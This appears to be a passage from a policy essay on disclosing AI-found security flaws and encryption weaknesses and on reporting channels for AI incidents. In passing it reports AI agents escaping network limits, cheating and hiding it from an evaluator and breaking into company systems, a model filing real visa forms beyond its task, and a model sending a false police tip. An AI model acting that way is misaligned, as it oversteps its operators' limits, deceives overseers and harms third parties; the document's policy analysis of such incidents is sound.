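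If the briefing did take place, its audience would have limited what Anthropic could safely include. The FSB's members include authorities from the United States, China, Japan and Germany, according to FStech's *Anthropic to brief financial watchdog on AI cyber risks*. All of them would want to prevent a global bank run, but their interests in an unrepaired flaw differ because some of their governments run cyber operations against one another. A list of flaws would have been dangerous to show them and of little use to a central bank governor.

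Finance officials could still act on a general account by telling banks to keep a list of the software they depend on, practise working without it, and agree on who repairs what first. The FSB's plenary also warned that patching could add to the problems "if rushed or poorly executed". If, for example, each untested patch has a 0.5% chance of causing an outage, a bank that installs 200 of them has a 63% chance of at least one outage. A supervisor can help by telling banks which services they may interrupt for testing and which they must keep running.

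### A weakness in encryption that nobody would name

Encryption protects messages, payments and passwords with mathematical problems thought too hard to solve. A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could solve some of them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore published "post-quantum" standards that rely on different mathematics, and organisations have been slowly adopting them.

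Anthropic had already published some results of this kind without much risk. In July 2026 it described weaknesses that researchers had found with Mythos in a proposed signature scheme and in a deliberately reduced version of a common cipher. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the findings did not affect any system in use, so nobody had to repair anything before publication.

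Other findings did concern encryption in use, and the companies took those to the government. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), in private talks that had been going on since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office that works with AI companies, that they were making much faster progress than expected. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

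The existence of the companies' discoveries stayed secret for months. On 2 December the NSA urged the owners of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, citing the discoveries as one reason. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also said, in a joint statement with two other agencies, that the discoveries did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies backed the call. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) notes that the NSA did not say what the discoveries were or which systems had the weakness.

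Some people outside the AI companies and the US government knew more. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that "we were briefed on something" and that he could not yet give all the details. British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected both statements the next day, along with an outside expert's attempt to work out from the NSA's guidance which kinds of encryption were probably weak.

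The public warning was urgent, reassuring and vague, and people guessed at what it left out. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, described online fears that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being exposed. Cryptocurrency prices plunged and cybersecurity shares soared, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*. A US official said that "people don't need to hoard food".

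Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had added to the confusion by publishing papers on possible weaknesses in the mathematics behind some post-quantum standards. The papers were unrelated to the secret findings, and independent cryptographers did not consider the attack they described practical. But a reader who mistook the papers for part of those findings could easily have concluded that the government was telling everyone to move to a system that was also broken.

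The confusion resembled a banking panic in which nobody would name the one weak bank. Naming the weak encryption might have calmed people who used something else, but it would also have told attackers where to look. A finance minister with a weak bank usually doesn't face this conflict, because prudence and the fear of panic are both reasons to say less.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) criticised the government's silence and called panic an expensive way to carry out a major upgrade. Soghoian wanted officials to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk, and he wanted NIST, not the NSA, to speak for the government. The choice matters because the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it may gain when a weakness stays secret. Its public call for faster upgrades, though, is some evidence that it put protection first here.

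On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave their own account, saying that their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They had promptly reported these to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They planned to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years early.

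The public therefore learned what to do but not exactly why. That was enough for companies that run their own systems to start work, but most households and small firms could only wait for their suppliers.

### Should the research have stopped?

The NSA reportedly went further than asking for discretion. The *New York Times* reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to Faisal (2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reported a request to pause but could not establish whether all the companies had complied. Soghoian cited a Reuters report that the NSA had already imposed a shutdown and was proposing rules for future research.

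The companies announced no pause in their joint statement. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because limiting one kind of research at a few companies would hardly slow AI as a whole. There probably was some kind of request, since several news organisations reported one, but its terms and effect are unclear.

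Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argued against slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She accepted that researchers should take care over disclosing a discovery that threatens systems in use, especially when people need time to assess and reduce the danger, but she distinguished this from slowing discovery itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a handful of companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the subject, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

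Suppose five other laboratories each have a 10% chance per year of finding the same weakness. The chance that at least one of them finds it is then 41% within a year and 79% within three. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately, which suggests that the real chance of rediscovery is not small. If American companies stopped work, they would know less about which systems were in danger and might not learn that a rival had caught up.

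The argument for a pause is that rivals could steal any further results, including discoveries they could not have made alone. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work. A pause makes sense if the companies' security is poor and rivals are more likely to steal the answer than to find it. If rivals can do the mathematics themselves, a pause mostly holds back the defenders. Restricting the work to a small team is a compromise, because the search continues with fewer people to steal from.

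Defenders also needed the research to choose a remedy. People had to study both the weaknesses and the post-quantum standards before the companies could say the standards did not share those weaknesses. A government that stopped all such work would be asking everyone to move to systems that fewer people had tested.

The secrecy has no obvious end date because no single patch would fix the problem. Millions of organisations have to change their encryption, and the NSA warned that adversaries were already storing encrypted information, hoping to read it later. Suppose a hospital needs three years to change its systems and must keep each patient's record private for ten. A spy could copy a record sent on the last day of the old encryption and still do harm by reading it ten years later, so the hospital would want the method kept secret for thirteen years. With the five laboratories in the calculation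 above, someone else would almost certainly have found the method by then, so a government that waited until publication was completely safe would end up keeping it only from the people it was trying to protect.

### PHP and the leak before the patch

In October 2026, The Next Web reported that security researchers had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The researchers had found the flaws during audits that used OpenAI and Google models, and had told PHP's developers. That month, the two groups tried to handle the flaws in the ordinary way, and the developers prepared patches and set a date for releasing them.

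News of critical vulnerabilities in PHP leaked a day early, according to Poireault (2026) in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. The developers released the patches on 21 October. By then, several security companies had seen attempts to exploit the flaws, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*.

The leak cannot explain all of these attempts. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first to 17 October, about three days before the flaws became publicly known. At least one outsider apparently knew about them for several days when almost no website owners did, and may have heard about them privately or discovered them independently. Secrecy helps only while attackers are also unaware of the flaws, and the people keeping the secret may not notice when attackers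 find out.

Website owners also had trouble acting on the news. They spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Many servers were running outdated versions. Some large organisations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access to their sites, TechTarget later reported. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK.

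The outcome was much better than it might have been, mainly because the patches were nearly ready. If the leak had come a month earlier, the public would have had the bad news without the remedy, as Northern Rock's savers did. Anyone who plans to keep a flaw secret until a certain date should therefore draft the announcement, and if possible the patch, well before then.

The developers treated a third flaw differently, making it public before repairing it and leaving the patch for a routine release. They did so because an attacker would need "a very unlikely combination" of settings, according to Constantin (2026) in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*. They judged the flaw by how much harm it could do, and did not assume that every security problem had to stay secret until it was fixed.

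By the end, the public knew almost everything about the PHP flaws and could check whether the patches worked. Outsiders still cannot do that for the encryption weaknesses or for most of what Mythos found.

### What ministers can do with an AI finding

The Early Warning Exercise brings together people who can, at least in principle, act on its warnings. A finance minister can ask for higher bank capital or arrange a guarantee. But none of the ministers could have repaired PHP, so telling dozens more people about the flaws before the patch was ready would have made a leak more likely without helping with the repair.

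But ministers can deal with the weaknesses that made the flaw so troublesome. They can pay to maintain widely used software that has few funders, and require banks to know what software they run and replace outdated versions. Tobias Adrian of the IMF gave governments similar advice in April, urging them to be "extremely proactive" about their cyber security policies, according to Bloomberg Law's *IMF Urges Nations to Stay at Frontier of Mounting AI Risks* (2026). These measures take months or years, so ministers do not need to hear about a flaw while it is still secret. They could learn just as much from an honest account of the PHP episode a few weeks afterwards.

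The weakness in encryption is the harder case because governments had to act before anyone could safely explain the problem. Without government pressure, many organisations would have kept to their old timetables. A private briefing could have helped ministers set budgets and deadlines before the public warning caused a rush.

Even a briefing without technical details can help an attacker, because it confirms that there is a weakness to find. Suppose a criminal group could spend $10 million looking for a weakness that would be worth $50 million. If it thinks the chance of success is 5%, the expected return is only $2.5 million, so it doesn't search. If a government then confirms that somebody else has found one, the group may raise its estimate to 60%, which makes the expected return $30 million, three times the cost of the search.

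How much an announcement helps attackers depends on what they already believed. Every competent attacker assumes that operating systems contain undiscovered flaws, so Anthropic's announcement that Mythos had found thousands of them revealed little about where to look, though it did show that AI could find them quickly. Experts had much more confidence in the mathematics of encryption, so the news that researchers had found a weakness there was a surprise and could have prompted new searches. The companies would not say exactly when they had made their discoveries, perhaps because the dates might show a rival how long the work takes.

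Keeping a warning general usually makes it safe in finance, but not always with AI findings. The IMF's October figure on cyberattacks did not point to any particular flaw, whereas even a one-sentence warning about a single discovery reveals much more. An AI company that briefs the FSB could safely tell it how long repairs usually take, how many banks depend on the same few suppliers and which services would fail together. The company should leave out any unrepaired weakness whose existence would be a surprise, unless the officials being briefed can act on it before the public finds out.

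## Private channels for AI findings, existing and proposed

No law governed whether, when or how fully Anthropic briefed the FSB about Mythos. Some jurisdictions, including the European Union and a few American states, require private reports about AI, but each report goes to the authorities that asked for it. AI has no known equivalent of the Early Warning Exercise. Governments that want an international view rely mainly on two assessments that experts write for publication.

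### Assessments that anyone can read

World leaders asked for the older of the two, the International AI Safety Report, at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. Its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026 and describes a long review. Representatives nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations commented on a draft, as did Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but the writers had the final say. By this account, the governments' representatives saw the text early but did not get a fuller version of it.

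The report's summary of biological risks gives a conclusion without the hazardous details. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A policymaker can act on that conclusion without knowing which steps the models might help with, but an outside scientist can't use it to judge the quality of the tests.

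The other assessment comes from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), whose 40 members include experts from the United States, China, Russia and Iran. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, which the UN scheduled for presentation to governments in Geneva that month. Its job is to synthesise existing research, which gives it no right to demand a company's unpublished results. The panel acknowledged the consequences, writing that government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share".

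The General Assembly also barred the panel from military subjects, so the panel leaves out military misuse of chemical and biological technologies. It wrote that AI was lowering the expertise that terrorists and other private groups need to misuse these technologies, but that the extent of the danger remained poorly understood. Governments may have classified evidence on this question, but a published synthesis can't use it.

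The panel drew more directly on company evidence in its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, released in September. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) got past network restrictions during cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel used both companies' disclosures, wider research and an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It would have had much less evidence if the companies had not disclosed what happened.

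Neither body's account of how it works mentions a confidential annex or a private briefing. The two also overlap. Yoshua Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, at least two other panel members advised on the safety report, and the panel cites that report for some of its main points about testing. Governments that read both therefore hear partly from the same people about the same public evidence.

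### What developers tell Brussels

Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show they meet the Act's safety rules by following a code of practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act.

A company that follows the code sends the AI Office a full Model Report by the time it puts a model on the EU market. In it, the company explains which dangers it looked for, how it tested for them and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company publishes a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce large-scale risks, and it can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or expose commercial secrets.

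A developer may, however, black out passages that national security law forbids it to share with the AI Office. If the US government classified a discovery like the encryption weaknesses of 2026, an American company could keep it from the AI Office without violating the code.

Developers must also report serious incidents. The code gives them two days after learning that a model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They have ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They must then send follow-up reports at least every four weeks until they have resolved the problem.

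Article 90 of the EU AI Act also lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The experts must give their reasons and the relevant facts in writing. The AI Office informs a board of representatives from every member country, and the Commission may then demand documents or test the model. If it finds serious danger, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

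These powers are much stronger than those of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which cannot fine anyone. But Article 90 does not oblige the Commission to act on an alert or to publish it, so outsiders may find these alerts as hard to count as the ESRB's secret warnings. Like the UN panel, the experts need evidence before they can suspect anything, but their problem is milder because they can ask the Commission to request it from a developer. The Commission decides whether to do so.

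### California's sealed reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Under the law, developers send reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also plans for earthquakes and wildfires.

The law as passed requires the largest developers to send the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. One such risk is that an unreleased model, used to write code for its successor, could evade the company's controls. Outsiders would otherwise have little chance of hearing about this kind of risk, because the model has no customers yet.

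Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The public cannot obtain the summaries or the incident reports through the state's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the office must produce an annual report that anonymises and combines the details of the incidents.

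Anonymity may not work well here because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. A reader who learns that one of them lost control of a model for a weekend could probably guess which, whereas nobody can tell which hospital made a mistake in a report about thousands of them. The office may also have so few incidents to combine that it has to choose between publishing details that identify a company and publishing almost nothing.

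The larger gap is that a developer may not have to tell the state when its agents break into another company. State officials said the OpenAI break-in fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the think tank GovAI. SB 53 counts losing control of a model as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

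Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, called the narrower coverage a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

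OpenAI notified EU authorities about the break-in, but GovAI pointed out that the EU rules don't require an outside investigation or oblige developers to share the lessons with one another. A rival laboratory with the same weakness in its test environment would have learned about it from the news.

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws that include incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*. New York allows 72 hours for a report and puts its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California applies its law may affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

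### Near misses and lawsuits

The US government began building its own channel in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted real visa applications to the State Department. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a visa form but could not load it, so it used the real form on a department website. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

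The White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and assigned a defence official to design the process. NIST, NSA and CISA (the agency that protects civilian infrastructure from cyberattacks) then issued voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which covers agents in training and testing. The agencies define a control incident as significant action that an agent takes without being instructed to and that breaks its operator's limits. The definition doesn't require anyone to be hurt, so both the visa forms and the OpenAI break-in would probably qualify.

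The agencies also want to hear about near misses, events that could easily have become incidents. They ask developers to work with those affected, notify the government and share information with the public, listing the steps in that order. Their document is labelled "TLP:CLEAR", meaning anyone may share it. The label comes from the Traffic Light Protocol, which cybersecurity teams use to mark who may see information. Its strictest label, red, restricts information to the people who received it. An international briefing could use the same labels to mark what ministers may repeat at home.

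Companies have a good reason not to be candid, even in private. A useful report lists what failed, who knew and when, which is information a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want. GovAI therefore proposes testing "safe harbor" arrangements, in which a company that reports early and honestly gets some legal protection. Aviation has long had a similar arrangement. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the regulator usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. For AI, the protection would have to be narrow enough that a company couldn't avoid compensating the victims of a disaster by reporting it.

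A deadline also depends on when somebody notices the problem. Hoefer writes that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. That would probably have met a deadline of 15 days from discovery, although the police had held the false report for more than two months.

### Tests before release

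Government testers can find problems that a company missed or preferred not to look for. The UK's AI Security Institute examines models before and after release, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 to give its American counterpart similar access. The American office has changed its name twice since then and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI).

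These tests already resemble coordinated disclosure. In 2025 the American office told OpenAI about two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a tool that uses websites on a person's behalf. An attacker could have combined them with another technique to control the agent's session and impersonate the user on other sites. The testers knew exactly whom to tell, and OpenAI could fix the flaws itself, which it did within one business day. It then described the case publicly.

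Dangerous abilities are harder to deal with than flaws. If testers conclude that a model can help someone build a weapon, the developer can add safeguards or delay the release, but a competitor's model may have the same ability a few months later. The institutes can tell their own governments but have no general duty to tell others. Developers gave the institutes access voluntarily, so a company that disliked how they used a result could stop cooperating.

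The British institute, which runs private tests, also provides part of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, the best-known public assessment. Nothing in the report's description of its methods indicates that its writers have access to confidential test results.

### A clearing house and a stability board

In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed that the United States handle dangerous AI abilities through coordinated disclosure, a practice borrowed from software security. "Finders", such as developers and outside testers, would report evidence of dangerous dual-use abilities (those with both helpful and harmful uses) to a government coordinator. The coordinator would assess the reports and pass the serious ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies that could prepare a response. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary.

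Unlike a software flaw, a dangerous ability can't be patched out of every future model. The UN panel also points out that nobody can take back a model once its developer has released it for download. The plan's main benefit is therefore to give defenders time. If one company finds that its model can do something dangerous and its rivals are eight months behind, the defenders have at most eight months, minus the time the company takes to decide whether to tell them.

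The 2026 talks between AI companies and the National Security Agency about encryption resembled this plan, but no publicly known procedure set out who should be told what. A coordinator without the agency's code-breaking role would have less reason to leave a weakness unfixed.

Other proposals draw on financial regulation. In a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman called for a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the FSB. They also wanted a scientific body like the UN's climate panel, a role the UN's AI panel now partly fills. The FSB model is attractive because it needs no treaty. Its members are regulators who compare observations, agree on standards and apply them in their own countries.

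That works because most FSB members supervise important banks and can inspect their books. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose AI models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. On an AI stability board of 25 countries, the US and Chinese authorities would have jurisdiction over most of the developers, and the other 23 members would depend on what those authorities and the companies chose to share. Those members could still contribute, since they supervise the banks, hospitals and power companies that use the models.

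The table compares the main European and American channels with the think tank's proposal.

| Channel | Sender | Audience | Written record | Public output | Duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 90 alert | Independent scientific panel | AI Office, which informs member countries | Reasoned alert | None required | The Commission may act but need not |
| EU Model Report | Developer | AI Office | Full report, minus anything national security law protects | A summary where necessary | No automatic duty, but the Commission can demand changes |
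| EU incident report | Developer | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Initial, follow-up and final reports | None required | The developer must report on its corrective measures |
| California risk summary | Large developer | Office of Emergency Services | Summary, usually quarterly | None required | None |
| California incident report | Developer | Office of Emergency Services | Incident report | Anonymised annual report from 2027 | None set out for the state |
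| US federal incident notice | Developer, voluntarily | NIST, NSA and CISA | Evidence and an after-action report | Encouraged | None |
| Government testing | Testing institute | The developer and the institute's government | Test results | Only some results | None in law |
| Proposed US clearing house | Developers and other finders | Government coordinator, then defenders | Report to the coordinator | For the coordinator to decide | Defenders would follow up serious reports |

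Nobody in the last column has a duty as clear as "act or explain". Most of these channels place an obligation on the reporting company but leave the government free to read the report and do nothing.

### One finding on two routes

Suppose a developer finds on 1 March that its unreleased model can write working attacks on many kinds of controllers, the small computers that run pumps in water plants. It plans to release the model in Europe on 1 July, and rival models will have the same ability by 1 November. The developer can report each flaw to the manufacturer concerned, as security researchers normally do. But dozens of other manufacturers and thousands of water plants also need to know that attacks on such equipment will soon become easy.

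On the European route, the developer has no incident to report, because nobody has attacked anything. Its Model Report is due by 1 July, and from it the AI Office learns that the model is very good at attacking industrial equipment, which tests showed this, and how the developer will stop customers from misusing it. The Office can question the developer or demand stronger safeguards. It can also alert national cybersecurity agencies, but by then defenders have only four of the original eight months left. If the developer decides not to offer the model in Europe, it owes no Model Report, and the AI Office may never hear of the problem.

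The European route is better for controlling the model than for protecting the water plants. The AI Office has legal power over the developer, and the scientific panel can press for action if it learns enough to send an alert, but neither maintains the plants' equipment.

On the clearing house route, the developer reports the ability on 3 March, and within a week the coordinator tells the agency responsible for protecting water systems. That agency contacts manufacturers and asks plants to list their controllers and disconnect the ones that don't need internet access. The coordinator might also ask the company to postpone the release or block certain requests. Defenders get more than seven of the eight months if the developer recognises the danger at once and the coordinator does not take months to assess the report.

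This route covers only the United States, though. Suppose 60% of the plants with vulnerable controllers are in other countries. The coordinator could warn their governments one by one, beginning with close allies, but the plan doesn't entitle them to a warning. A government that learns nothing until November would have the same weak equipment as the United States but would not have had the chance to prepare.

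### The case for a closed international briefing

A regular closed briefing could fill that gap. Ministers would not need the details of any attack. They could hear in April, for example, that AI was about to make industrial controllers much easier to attack, and that water companies should find out which controllers they had installed. Attackers already assume such equipment has flaws, so this general warning would probably reveal little to them.

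The UN panel's brief also argues that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. If ten developers each had the same odd failure once every two years on average, each might dismiss its one case as a fluke, but a body that heard from all ten would see about ten cases in that time and have good reason to investigate. At present the cases could end up in Brussels, Sacramento, Washington and London, under different definitions and confidentiality rules.

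Ministers might also speak more openly in private. According to the UN panel, most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to keep up with AI. A minister may not want to admit in public that nobody in the government knows which software runs the national power grid. Participants in the Early Warning Exercise valued comparing problems of this kind more than the presentations.

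The UN panel wants sustained talks between developers, governments and scientists, and calls the existing venues "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It suggests the UN as one possible host because every country could take part. It does not ask for the talks to be secret.

### The case against it

The briefing could come to serve the interests of developers, who know the most about their models and would supply most of the evidence. They could draw attention to dangers that make their products look powerful and away from their own carelessness. IMF economists deferred to the central banks of rich countries before 2008, and officials without technical staff of their own would be even more likely to defer to an AI company.

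Critics already accuse the UN panel of leaning this way. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that its brief on the OpenAI break-in treated a company's failure of oversight as a puzzle about the model and should have paid more attention to legal liability. The panel did discuss liability, however, and explaining how the agents behaved does not excuse the company that ran them. The critics could quote the brief and dispute it line by line, which they could not have done if the panel had briefed ministers in private.

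Publicity also helps outsiders look for conflicts of interest. Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. The UN panel lists its donors in its report, and members of the EU's scientific panel must publish declarations of interests. The organizers of a closed briefing could adopt both practices without revealing its findings. They could also invite testers and critics in addition to companies, though the testers and critics would still know less than the companies.

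A briefing for countries with advanced AI industries would probably leave out poorer countries, which use the same software and often have less money to replace it. The UN panel cites a count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Most IMF members lack direct access to the Early Warning Exercise, and such a briefing would reach even fewer countries.

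Inviting every country makes leaks more likely. If each listener has a 1% chance of leaking a secret, a briefing for one official from each of the UN's 193 members has an 86% chance of leaking. This is a strong reason not to discuss unrepaired flaws at any such meeting, but a much weaker reason to exclude countries from a briefing on patterns and preparations, where a leak would do little harm.

Rivalry between the United States and China would be harder to design around. Both would have to attend for the briefing to cover most of the leading developers, and each would learn from the other's warnings what was possible and roughly how soon. American officials already worry that China might steal the companies' cryptography research, so they are unlikely to present it in front of Chinese ministers. Each government might bring only findings that were already public or that embarrassed the other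 side. Even so, both have water plants and banks to protect, and they could exchange near misses, repair times and the names of overstretched software projects without revealing what their best models could do.
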